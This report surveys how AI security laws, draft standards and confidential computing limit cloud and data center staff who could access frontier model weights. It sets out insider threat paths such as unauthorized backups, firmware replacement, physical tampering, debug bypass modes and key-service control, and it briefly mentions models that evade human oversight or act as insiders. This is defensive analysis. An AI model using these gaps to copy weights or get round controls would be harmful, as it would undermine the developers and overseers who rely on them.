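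New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same wording on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The developer must also describe how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of a model. That could include an employee's secret use, although the law's example is a model that gets around human oversight.

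The duty falls on large "frontier developers," and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model. So a company that only rents out servers is not covered. Amazon, Google and Microsoft train their own models, but that wouldn't obviously make them responsible for a customer's models.

New York could become stricter than California without a new law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act and has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. Detailed rules on infrastructure staff would fit that experience, but the department doesn't have to write them.

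### How an Illinois audit could reach the lower layers

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. Developers must "implement, comply with, and publish" their frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). From January 1, 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state.

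The auditor checks the developer against the developer's own framework, so a framework with few commitments leaves little to check. But a general commitment can lead an auditor to layers that the framework never mentions. Suppose the imaginary developer from the grading examples has written, "Only staff with a documented need may have access to model weights." To test this, the auditor needs a list of everyone who can read the weights and of every place the weights are stored, including backups. The auditor then has to ask who can read the backups and whether anyone documented their need. If the developer rents its storage, the auditor has to get this information from the host.

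An auditor would also have to interpret vague terms. Testing OpenAI's approval rule for "critical infrastructure" requires deciding whether the phrase includes the management network. If a storage administrator could read the weights of Microsoft's most capable models, an auditor would have to report an exception to Microsoft's access rule or interpret the rule more narrowly.

Audits may not get this far, for three reasons. The auditor could accept the developer's own list of authorized people and never look beneath the application. The host isn't a party to the audit, so the auditor may have to rely on the host's existing SOC 2 reports, which are voluntary. And developers must update their frameworks every year, so a company worried about its first audit could make its promises vaguer. It can't drop the subject altogether, because the law requires the framework to cover cybersecurity.

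The European approach avoids the last problem because a signatory must achieve an adequate level of protection whatever its own framework includes. The AI Office can therefore ask about firmware even if the developer has never written about it. However, Illinois requires an independent check every year, while in Europe the developer may decide that its own experts are enough.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a voluntary national accord at the White House that includes a commitment to audits. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest hosts, are not signatories.

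### Who must comply, who checks, and the grades

| Text | Who must comply | Who checks | Where a host's administrator comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Signatories, for their own models | The Commission's AI Office | Her employer stores weights that the developer must protect |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | The state's Attorney General, with no required audit | She is an "internal or external" party |
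| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, from 2027 | The Department of Financial Services and the Attorney General, with no required audit | The same wording applies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, from 2027 | An independent auditor each year from 2028, and the Attorney General | An auditor may follow a developer's promise to her employer |

The three state laws are rated By reference at every layer because they rely on an outside document, the developer's own framework. They add legal force only to what that framework covers, so if it is Silent on firmware, the laws have no effect on firmware either. The White House accord is rated Silent at every layer because its general commitment to internal controls wouldn't change how anyone does a specific task, such as taking a backup.

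The Code has content of its own and therefore gets separate grades. The first six rows apply to the developer's own staff.

| Layer | EU Code | Wording that earns the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Implied | Decryption only to "non-persistent memory" |
| Firmware | Implied | "Attested trusted execution environments" |
| Remote console | Implied | Limits on shared accounts, and a second login factor |
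| Storage | Named | Access management on "all devices storing model parameters" |
| Network | Named | Measures against unauthorized network access |
| Physical machines | Named | Physical access to "data centres" |
| Cloud provider's staff, physical machines | Named | The same wording, for any system "hosting model parameters" |
| Cloud provider's staff, storage | Named | The registry of "all devices and locations" |
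| Cloud provider's staff, all other layers | Implied | Encryption in transit and protection of weights in use |

The firmware grade is the most generous. The Code never requires anyone to approve a firmware update, but attestation, a part of confidential computing, produces a signed report of the firmware a machine is running. An update changes that report, and somebody must then accept the new version before the machine can be trusted with the weights again. A developer could avoid that step by showing that confidential computing was unnecessary for its model or by achieving the same aim another way.

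## What do the newer data center standards ask of infrastructure staff?

Three documents from 2026 deal with the layers beneath the application more directly than RAND's 2024 benchmarks do. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, has drafted a standard under which nobody could work alone near the machines and AI chips would hide the weights from server administrators. A draft from NIST and a study by the Foundation for American Innovation discuss management controllers, which RAND's benchmarks leave out. None of the three sets a rule specifically for hypervisor administrators, and no developer or hosting company has to follow any of them. RAND has also presented a standard for SL3 at an event, but the program gives only its title.

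### A draft standard for SL5

The task force, which began in March 2025, is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers on their present course will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. The task force therefore wants them to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

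Thiergart and colleagues issued version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. The task force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and companies that rent out data center space.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, so it keeps the catalog's controls and adds instructions to some of them. For example, NIST tells organizations to let only certain people enter a facility without an escort and leaves a blank for who they are. Thiergart and colleagues fill the blank with people who hold the highest clearance the draft defines. They chose this format because high-security organizations already use the catalog and an overlay makes the additions easy to see.

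The first version covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Later versions are meant to add the rest, starting from the US Defense Department's requirements for clouds that hold secret information. For infrastructure staff, this means the March draft adds nothing to the groups of controls in NIST's catalog for maintenance, audit logs, backups and storage media. It has no new rule on who may service a server remotely or who keeps the storage logs.

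The draft aims to cover more than RAND's 2024 report, which deals with theft. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect models against tampering and loss of service, and they include the research behind a model and its inputs and outputs. The draft would therefore cover a server administrator who secretly altered a model.

### Enclaves and the nightly backup

A developer at SL5 would run its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines that run only tested and cryptographically signed software. Each enclave would occupy a single building and have no direct network link to any other enclave.

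Under the draft, hardware would cap how much data can leave an enclave. RAND's SL5 limit is 50 gigabytes a month, but the draft gives no figure because the right cap depends on the size of the model and the attackers the developer expects. Anything over the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. If a storage administrator's nightly copy to another site exceeded the cap, somebody would have to carry the excess out of the building on an encrypted drive.

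Two people would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights, one of them a "custodian" with the highest clearance. Thiergart and colleagues let each organization decide which commands need this approval. A developer could require it for researchers' requests but not for an automatic backup, although their emphasis on any operation that involves protected models suggests that backups should need it too.

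The draft would allow some remote work. Any machine with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area built to rules adapted from those for US intelligence facilities. A developer could make a distant office a Red Zone and connect it through encrypted links, whereas RAND's SL5 benchmark requires people to do nearly everything on site. An engineer at home couldn't open a remote console. The draft doesn't mention management controllers, so it's unclear whether an engineer in the approved office could open a console on a server inside an enclave. The draft does ban interactive coding inside enclaves, which suggests that it wouldn't allow console sessions either.

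### Five clearances for staff

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5). These levels rank people, unlike RAND's SL1 to SL5, which rank a developer's defenses.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Background disclosure, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement and consent to monitoring |
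| SenL-2 | Background disclosure | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | None beyond SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Background disclosure | More intensive than at SenL-2 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the person and with references | More intensive than at SenL-3 | Notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5, weight custodians | The same interviews, with checks repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

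The disclosure form is modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but an employer may check the answers only against sources open to private companies. Repeat checks are more frequent at higher levels, but even at SenL-5 they are less frequent than the six-monthly screening in RAND's SL3 benchmark.

Under the draft, a job's level depends on its access to the protected models and to "security-critical infrastructure." That second phrase is clearer than "direct access" in RAND's SL4, which could leave out a storage administrator who never opens the model file. A developer could hardly give a hypervisor administrator a low level just because she has no permission to use the model. How high she would rank depends on the level definitions, which are in a separate framework document.

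Under the draft's strictest rule, only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 employees and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and somebody must log what the visitor does. RAND's SL4 benchmark never allows third parties access to the protected hardware and does not specify how a hosting company or chip maker could repair it. The draft allows them in to make repairs under escort.

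Staffing each zone with two SenL-5 employees around the clock would take 336 hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs, not counting cover for vacations or time spent escorting visitors. Hardware in large AI clusters fails daily, so escorts would be busy. A developer might give its drive technicians SenL-5 clearance to avoid the need for escorts, but that would put them in the same tier as the custodians of the weights.

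Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" against the attackers they consider, and give this as a reason for requiring two people. They suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Nevo likewise includes personnel security in his proposed national program. California's privacy and background check laws and Illinois's biometric data law may also restrict the monitoring that the higher levels call for. The task force hasn't settled how to vet staff outside the United States.

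### Chips that don't trust their own server

AI chips, also called accelerators, receive programs and data from their server's main processor, the host. Whoever controls the host can normally read what passes through it and, on many systems, access the chip's memory as well. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself even if an attacker has full control of the host.

The weights would arrive encrypted. Before decrypting them, the accelerator would block the host's access to the part of the accelerator's memory that will hold them. It would then run the computation, encrypt any data that has to leave, and only then restore the host's access. Links between accelerators would also be encrypted, and the accelerators would check each other's identity without relying on the host. Server and hypervisor administrators could still start and stop the machine, but they would see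 only encrypted data.

The firmware rule is equally strict. An accelerator must reject any firmware its manufacturer has not signed, even from someone "with full host system access." All the other protections depend on this rule, because someone who could replace the firmware could turn off the memory isolation and the encryption. The rule moves authority from the server operations team to the engineers who sign updates at the chip company, so a corrupt engineer there could do more damage than any administrator at the data center.

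As a check on the manufacturer, developers must test a sample of accelerators before accepting a shipment, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip refuses unsigned firmware. The underlying NIST control also requires an assessment before an update, which should apply to new firmware. For other components, such as the server's own start-up firmware, the draft relies on existing government frameworks. Its firmware rule doesn't cover network cards, which RAND had singled out as a particularly large gap.

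No commercial accelerator that Thiergart and colleagues discuss meets all these demands. They describe three shortcomings:

- **Dependence on the host processor.** On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the server's main processor. A flaw there could expose the weights.
- **Physical attacks.** Commercial vendors leave these out of the threats they design against, so a technician who tampers with a chip is not their concern.
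- **Combined operations.** Existing designs don't stop a compromised host from stringing together approved operations, each harmless by itself, until they leak data.

One possible remedy is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the main processor from the trusted parts and has firmware check that tasks run in an approved order. Another is to merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that those programs can't leak data, alone or together. Developers could do the merging without a chip company's help, but it would make their software harder to build.

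Fixing the chips is slower because the features have to go in before the design is final. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell developers to write the requirements into purchase contracts and to approach manufacturers years ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that so few companies make AI hardware that buyers have little leverage. If the chip makers decline, the draft loses most of its protection against administrators. The task force lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

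### NIST's map of an AI data center

NIST's draft, SP 800-239, analyzes threats and gaps but does not list requirements. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay, to find what a standard for AI would need to add. NIST took comments from July 27 to September 25, 2026.

They divide a data center into four zones:

| Zone | What happens there | Infrastructure staff most involved |
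|---|---|---|
| Computing | Training models and answering requests on AI chips | Server and hypervisor administrators |
| Data storage | Keeping training data, models and checkpoints | Storage administrators |
| Access | Logging in users and administrators, and moving data in and out | Network engineers |
| Management | Configuring machines, storage, network and accounts, and monitoring all of them | Nearly all administrators |

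The management zone has the most power because administrators use it to set up the other zones, and the servers' management controllers connect to it through a separate network. Someone who took over the zone might therefore reach every controller at once. The zone also holds the logs and the security team's monitoring tools, so the people who can change a machine work in the same zone as the records of their changes. Guo and Tomlinson call for more logging, including reports on what administrators access, but don't recommend putting those records under a different team.

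The draft's threat list includes more of the lower layers than RAND's benchmarks do. It describes firmware threats as "among the most significant," and its examples include controllers with insecure remote interfaces and malicious start-up code that survives a factory reset. According to the draft, customers who rent a whole physical server could plant such code, so a host would have to worry about code left by the previous tenant.

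Guo and Tomlinson discuss how outsiders might attack hypervisors. They describe a malicious customer who escapes from a virtual machine into the host, and hypervisor flaws that could let an attacker interfere with a model. They don't discuss a hypervisor administrator who uses the access she already has, though the draft's general entry on insiders would include her. The draft also counts autonomous AI agents as insiders, as do Anthropic's policy and the EU code.

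AI data centers rely heavily on object storage, which uses labeled objects instead of files and folders and has only two basic operations, putting an object in and getting it out. A backup and an unauthorized copy would both begin with the same "get" in the storage log. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that each model's access history could help detect anomalies, and that high-security sites could limit how fast data leaves.

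The proposed solutions are less specific than the threats. The most useful for restraining staff is confidential computing, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as keeping data from "AI data center operators" as well as from hackers. They also recommend zero trust, which requires every user and device to keep proving its identity, because firewalls do little against people already inside. Their section on human approval for critical actions would be a natural place for a two-person rule on firmware, but its examples are about releasing the wrong AI model to the public.

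NIST and the task force differ on training across several sites. Writing for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson accept the practice, citing the dedicated fiber network that joins Microsoft's data centers, and list the threats to such links. The SL5 draft prohibits network connections between enclaves unless the task force becomes convinced that they can be secured. NIST's position suits companies that already train across sites, while the SL5 position gives an administrator at one site much less access to another.

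NIST has published very little about data center technicians, though it has written a good deal about how the hardware they work on could be attacked. Its separate work on buildings and personnel has yet to appear.

### Why existing standards may not be enough

Several companies' policies rely on outside standards for the layers they don't describe. On February 25, 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published a survey of the most widely used standards, including NIST SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The survey found that these standards had proven effective in the settings they were written for but were not designed for AI training.

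The mismatch arises partly because ordinary security watches traffic that enters and leaves a building, while a training cluster sends enormous volumes of data from chip to chip inside it. The Foundation doubts that some common monitoring methods can keep up. Responding to an alarm is also harder, because stopping a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time. A security team that suspects a storage administrator of making an extra copy would have to decide whether a log entry that may well be a routine backup justifies that cost.

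The Foundation finds that none of these standards covers checkpoint access well enough, so a developer could satisfy an auditor under one of them while controlling its checkpoints loosely. This weakens the "By reference" grades that some companies earn. The Foundation recommends treating the places that store checkpoints as high-privilege systems. A backup administrator who handles checkpoints would then face the controls that companies usually reserve for people who can change everyone else's permissions.

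The Foundation's most direct advice on infrastructure staff concerns the management systems. It wants operators to classify them as "Tier-0," the label for systems that control all the others. This means isolating their network, hardening access to the controllers and monitoring them where possible. It also advises operators to vet firmware suppliers and set rules for updates. RAND covered remote consoles only through a general rule on security settings, so the Foundation's advice applies more clearly to the engineers who use them.

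Like the task force, the Foundation prefers overlays to a completely new standard. It would start from the strictest set of controls in SP 800-53 and record where AI clusters need something different.

### What is public about RAND's SL3 standard

NIST held an online workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026, that its *Securing AI Data Center* describes as part of its work toward standards for AI data centers. The program lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND called "RAND SL3 Standard," right after Thiergart's talk on SL5, but gives no summary of Aguirre's talk. It is unclear whether RAND has released the standard.

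The new document's contents would matter more in the short term than those of the SL5 draft, because *Security* estimated that most frontier developers were only moving toward SL3. Google adopted RAND's SL3 goals without the measures, so a finished standard could also give it specific measures to follow. RAND's 2024 benchmarks leave several questions about SL3 open, such as whether a cloud provider's guards are acceptable and who should check the provider's insider program. The new document's title doesn't show whether it answers these questions, so this report doesn't grade it.

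### Cost, lost productivity and voluntary rules

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that some of their requirements depart significantly from current practice, and they do not estimate the cost. Researchers who work directly with the weights would no longer be able to write and run code interactively. Training across several sites might become impossible. The only workaround they offer is carrying each day's updates between buildings on physical media, which they call speculative.

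The task force mainly replies that it is asking companies to prepare for SL5, because a company that hasn't built the right rooms and ordered the right chips won't be able to choose it later. It also confines the strictest rules to the enclaves, so that AI models can write and run experiments elsewhere on the isolated network without full human review. It invites evidence that would change the requirements. These points address the complaint about researchers better than the one about staff, because the escort and two-person rules apply throughout the Red Zones, including remote offices.

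Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside." They favor a special-purpose building with fixed software, no network and very few people on site, and they report that engineers can balance security against usability. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from RAND, where Comer works, describes a similar design for running finished models and concludes that developers could build it today with proven technology.

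Such a building would mostly remove the insider problem, since it would have few administrators to vet and little for them to change. But RAND accepts that the design's restrictions limit general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A training cluster still needs technicians and administrators because it has daily failures and constantly changing software. The criticism is therefore weaker against the SL5 draft, which has to accommodate training and already limits the enclaves to minimal software.

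The objection that nobody has to comply is harder to answer. NIST's publication is voluntary, and the Foundation can only make recommendations. Under the SL5 draft, a developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its facilities, and the task force lists as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance. An executive who wanted to misuse a model would oversee the person certifying the controls meant to prevent it.

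State laws could give the documents some legal force. In Illinois, a developer that wrote the SL5 escort rule into its published framework would have to follow it, and from 2028 an auditor would check that it did. California requires developers to describe how they take account of national standards, which would probably include a finished NIST standard. But neither law requires developers to adopt the standards.

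The task force, NIST and the Foundation don't name any developer or host that has adopted their documents. The SL5 draft lists security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that this doesn't imply endorsement. According to MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers.

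### Grades for each layer

As with RAND's benchmarks, these grades count only what a document recommends, not the threats it lists. NIST's discussion of hypervisor flaws therefore doesn't earn a grade of Named. The first six rows apply to a developer's own staff.

| Layer | SL5 draft | NIST draft | Foundation for American Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Implied | Implied | By reference |
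| Firmware | Named | Named | Named |
| Remote console | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Storage | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Network | Named | Named | Named |
| Physical machines | Named | Excluded | By reference |
| Cloud provider's staff, physical machines | Named | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud provider's staff, all other layers | Implied | Implied | Excluded |

The SL5 draft's hypervisor grade is based on its rule that no one who controls the host may read the accelerator's memory, and NIST's is based on confidential computing. The draft's storage grade is lower than RAND's because the draft regulates operations on the weights but does not discuss the systems that store them. Its grade for a provider's physical staff is based on its escort rule for vendors.

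The Foundation gets "By reference" grades because it advises starting with SP 800-53. It gets "Excluded" grades for a cloud provider's staff because it studied only data centers with one owner and one tenant.

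## What limits cloud and data center staff, whatever the policies say?

Hosting companies restrict their own staff in ways that AI developers' policies don't mention, so a layer may still be protected even if a policy omits it. Amazon designed its cloud servers so that its operators can't log in to them. Confidential computing can go further by keeping weights unreadable to the people who administer a machine, but it protects much less against physical tampering. In 2025, Anthropic published a design for protecting its weights this way and described the work as early. Auditors examine many other controls on administrators, but the public can read few of their reports.

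### What silence can mean

A grade of Silent means that a company has promised nothing about a layer. The company's head of security could reasonably object, for three reasons, that the grade is a poor guide to its actual defenses.

Published policies are summaries. Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls when it activated ASL-3 and highlighted four of them, and Amazon calls its security appendix a brief summary. A company may have strict internal rules for firmware but not think they belong in a document about dangerous capabilities.

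Publishing security details can also help attackers. RAND accepts that developers can't responsibly share everything about their security with outsiders. That is a good reason to withhold network diagrams or alarm thresholds, but a weaker reason to withhold a rule such as requiring two engineers to approve each firmware update. An attacker who learns that rule learns mainly that he would have to corrupt both engineers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published how it keeps its operators out of customers' servers, and evidently doesn't think this weakens the design.

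Hosts also have their own controls. A developer that rents its machines may have no authority over the hypervisor and so be unable to promise anything about it. In that case, the host's documentation is the better place to look. A company such as Google can't use this defense for machines it runs itself.

Outsiders can't tell whether any of these explanations is true. A developer with excellent unpublished controls and one with none could publish the same policy. RAND accepts the need for some secrecy, but it also warns against leaving security entirely to a company's own judgment when the public bears some of the risk, because one security team's "idiosyncratic view" could have consequences far beyond the company. A company can also drop an unpublished control to save time or money without breaking a promise, and an auditor who checks a developer against its own framework, as Illinois will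 require, would have nothing to compare it with.

If a company's policy doesn't mention these staff, that is therefore good evidence that the company hasn't committed to limiting them, but weak evidence that it has no defenses against them. To learn about the defenses, an outsider needs evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word, such as a signed report from the hardware, an independent review of the host or an audit.

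### Confidential computing, step by step

Encryption protects files on a disk and data crossing a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to compute with it. At that point, whoever controls the machine can usually read its memory. Methods that compute directly on encrypted data are far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, cites a system that produces about 0.2 tokens per second. At that rate, a 300-word summary for the insurance analyst would take more than half an hour.

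Confidential computing accepts that the machine must decrypt the weights and limits where this can happen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design (Pattern Labs is an AI security company). The design assumes that the attacker, who might be an administrator, controls every machine and storage system outside a protected area called an enclave. It works as follows:

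1. The developer encrypts the weights and places the key in a key management service, a system that uses keys only on behalf of callers its rules allow. The encrypted file can then go into ordinary cloud storage.
2. The host's software starts a small program inside an enclave. The hardware isolates and encrypts the enclave's memory, so neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read it, and debugging tools don't work there.
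3. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed report containing fingerprints of the program, its operating system and the start-up process. The report also carries a temporary public key whose private half stays in the enclave.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved code. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it over.
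5. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answers.

The host's programs relay messages between the enclave and the key service, but the important messages are encrypted. If a hypervisor administrator takes a snapshot of the machine, the weights in it are unreadable. The storage administrator's nightly backup contains only the encrypted file.

Copying the file leaves no trace in the query log, but nobody can use the copy without the key, and the key service can log every request for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers keep the key service for especially risky models offline except when an enclave needs it. Requests at any other time would then fail.

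AI chips complicate the design because they are separate from the main processor. Chips that support confidential computing receive encrypted data and decrypt it in their own protected memory. Other chips have to be attached to an enclave on the main processor, and the data travels to them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this second approach as "not airtight."

The paper's design covers only running a finished model, not training it, which is when developers save many checkpoints. According to the paper, insecure backups can defeat the protection. The enclave doesn't help if a storage administrator's backup system already holds a copy made before the developer encrypted the model.

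### Whom it leaves in the trusted group

A developer that uses confidential computing no longer has to trust most of a machine's administrators with its model weights. It still has to trust other people, some of whom matter more than before.

| Staff | What confidential computing changes | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor administrators | They can't read the enclave's memory | Stop the machine or refuse to start it |
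| Server operations team | NVIDIA's chips close the management controller's routes to customer data | Turn the machine off |
| Storage and backup administrators | They hold only an encrypted file | Delete the file, or keep a copy in case the key leaks |
| Network engineers | They carry encrypted traffic | Cut the connection |
| Data center technicians | Encrypted links between chips stop simple forms of tapping | Tamper in more sophisticated ways |
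| Engineers who write, approve or build the enclave's code | Nothing | Let through code that leaks the weights |
| People who set the key service's rules | Nothing | Decide who gets the key |
| Chip and firmware vendors | Nothing | Sign the firmware and attestations that everyone else relies on |

Permission to stop a machine is a smaller danger here, because using it could interrupt the service but wouldn't reveal the weights. NVIDIA says its confidential computing software does not protect against this.

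The people who set the key service's rules are the most powerful group left. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, whoever may edit those rules "can technically decrypt" the model. The cloud provider's own key service is usually the most convenient, but a developer that uses it has to trust the provider again, because the provider has access to the machines that hold the key. Amazon has removed all human access to the machines behind its key service, according to its safety framework. The developer can instead build its own service, which is hard to do well, or generate the key inside the enclave and keep it there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as requiring the key to be generated and kept in the enclave.

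Code approval has a similar weakness. If one party builds the enclave program alone, the others can't be sure that it matches the source code they reviewed. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the results are identical. The key service also has to stop accepting old versions once someone finds a flaw in them.

Chip vendors are harder to check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how NVIDIA's system works from "fragmented and incomplete information," because only one component, a driver module, is open source. A customer can confirm that a chip is running NVIDIA-approved firmware but can't read the firmware.

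An attestation also identifies the code without showing that it is sound, and it gives no protection if the system is set to ignore it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at a small AI host whose server was running in a developer bypass mode. Miller knew of only one professional audit of the software that several such hosts share. Large developers have bigger security teams, but a team under pressure to restore a service could be tempted to leave a similar setting on.

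None of this restrains a developer's executives, because they employ the people who approve the code and set the rules for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a stricter arrangement for the most dangerous models, in which the weights stay sealed from the start of training and even the developer can't read them directly. That arrangement would be harder for a chief executive to undo if an outside party controlled the key.

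### The technician in the room

At SL4, RAND asks for confidential computing that can withstand physical attacks, and it noted in 2024 that the versions for GPUs lacked this protection. NVIDIA has since made progress. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats the company designs against, such as a device attached to a server's internal connections to read the traffic. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" without explaining where the line is between the two. The SL5 draft's statement that commercial vendors leave out physical attacks is therefore a little too broad.

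Each generation of chips has also encrypted more of the traffic between processors. In the eight-GPU servers of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, while the Blackwell generation encrypts it. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin system, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in a rack. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would fill nearly 1,400 such racks, so the developer would also have to protect the links between them.

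NVIDIA's protection for Hopper and Blackwell depends on the server's Intel or AMD main processor. After researchers reported a new physical attack in October 2025, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that attacks of this type remain out of scope for its products. AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek. Researchers at KU Leuven and elsewhere found in 2025 that limited physical access to a server can be enough to defeat even the most advanced confidential computing.

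The chip makers' argument is reasonable, because the host controls the room and they don't. But this means confidential computing puts the fewest limits on the staff who replace drives and AI chips, who may not have an account on any machine. A developer therefore still needs rules for the building. Amazon's separation of data center staff from software staff helps, and RAND's SL5 rule that nobody works near the hardware alone would do more.

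Confidential computing protects a developer better against a dishonest employee of a cloud company than against the company itself. A company trying to steal a competitor's weights would control the building, the technicians and the schedule of inspections. Confidential computing would make the theft much more difficult and harder to hide, but chip vendors don't promise to prevent it under their current threat models. The technology therefore only partly addresses Habryka's worry about executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

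### Whose weights it protects today

A company can use confidential computing to protect its customers' prompts, its own weights or both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims, with a separate design for each. Most of the recent announcements are about protecting prompts.

The exception is Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 18, 2025), which lists securing Claude's weights as one of its two purposes. It describes a small trusted program, the loader, which would be the only software able to decrypt the weights. The loader would accept only programs signed by a server that checks that several engineers have reviewed the code. Everything else on the machine could change without affecting the security of the weights.

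Anthropic called this "just a sketch" of its research. The loader runs in a virtual machine that the hypervisor isolates, and the company said the technology for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips wasn't yet well established. In the meantime, it would "rely on our compute providers" for the security of the hypervisor and the data center. This is the clearest published explanation of Anthropic's silence about hypervisors. The company had thought about that layer and left it to its hosts, whose administrators and technicians remained in the trusted group. The statement dates from 2025, and Anthropic may have gone further since.

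Anthropic was also considering features that would address misuse as well as theft. One would add another bandwidth limit on servers that hold decrypted weights. Another would run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests. The classifier would then screen requests even from a server administrator who secretly started an approved copy of a model. Today's enclaves don't require this screening, because they control what code runs but not who sends requests.

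OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026, that the company had begun testing Private Inference with a few business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that customers' prompts and the model's answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, so OpenAI can't read them. That description doesn't cover OpenAI's model weights. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how the system works and was acquiring more confidential computing capacity.

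The Canadian developer Cohere offers a similar service. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't leak data. Cohere's *Security Model* is unusually frank about hosts, describing the infrastructure provider as "highly privileged" and able, without confidential computing, to read anything in a server's memory. But its stated goal is to protect prompts and responses. Google also has a service, Private AI Compute, but *OpenPcc* describes its assurances as difficult to verify.

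The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that these clouds will also protect model weights, because a thief would have to break the same defenses that guard users' queries. That is true only if the developer releases the key to the weights only to the enclave. A developer could protect its customers' prompts and still keep a readable copy of the model where its own storage staff can reach it. The essay puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such clouds by mid-2027 at about 70 percent.

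OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has published an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that locks model weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips. The demonstration therefore doesn't yet show that the system would work in a data center.

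Developers may be doing more than they announce. The EU code lists confidential computing for every model its security chapter covers, so a signatory that doesn't use it should have given the AI Office a reason, but those explanations aren't public. A developer that serves one model from several kinds of chips has to protect all of them, because a thief needs only the copy on the least protected kind.

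### Operators who cannot log in

Hosts can also restrict their own staff without confidential computing, as Amazon does with its Nitro servers. AWS says in its documentation that even its most senior operators must do maintenance through a limited set of administrative commands, that none of these commands can reach customers' data, and that it logs and audits their use.

So the objection about silence is partly right. If Anthropic runs Claude on these servers, Amazon's design restrains Amazon's hypervisor administrators even if Anthropic's policy doesn't mention them.

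AWS's statement covers servers and their attached drives, but developers often keep weights in object storage, a separate service that Amazon's framework doesn't list among those without human access. The protection also restrains only AWS's staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that cloud services have administrative interfaces that let someone shut down, duplicate or reconfigure the service. The developer's own cloud administrators use such interfaces every day, and AWS's design isn't meant to stop them.

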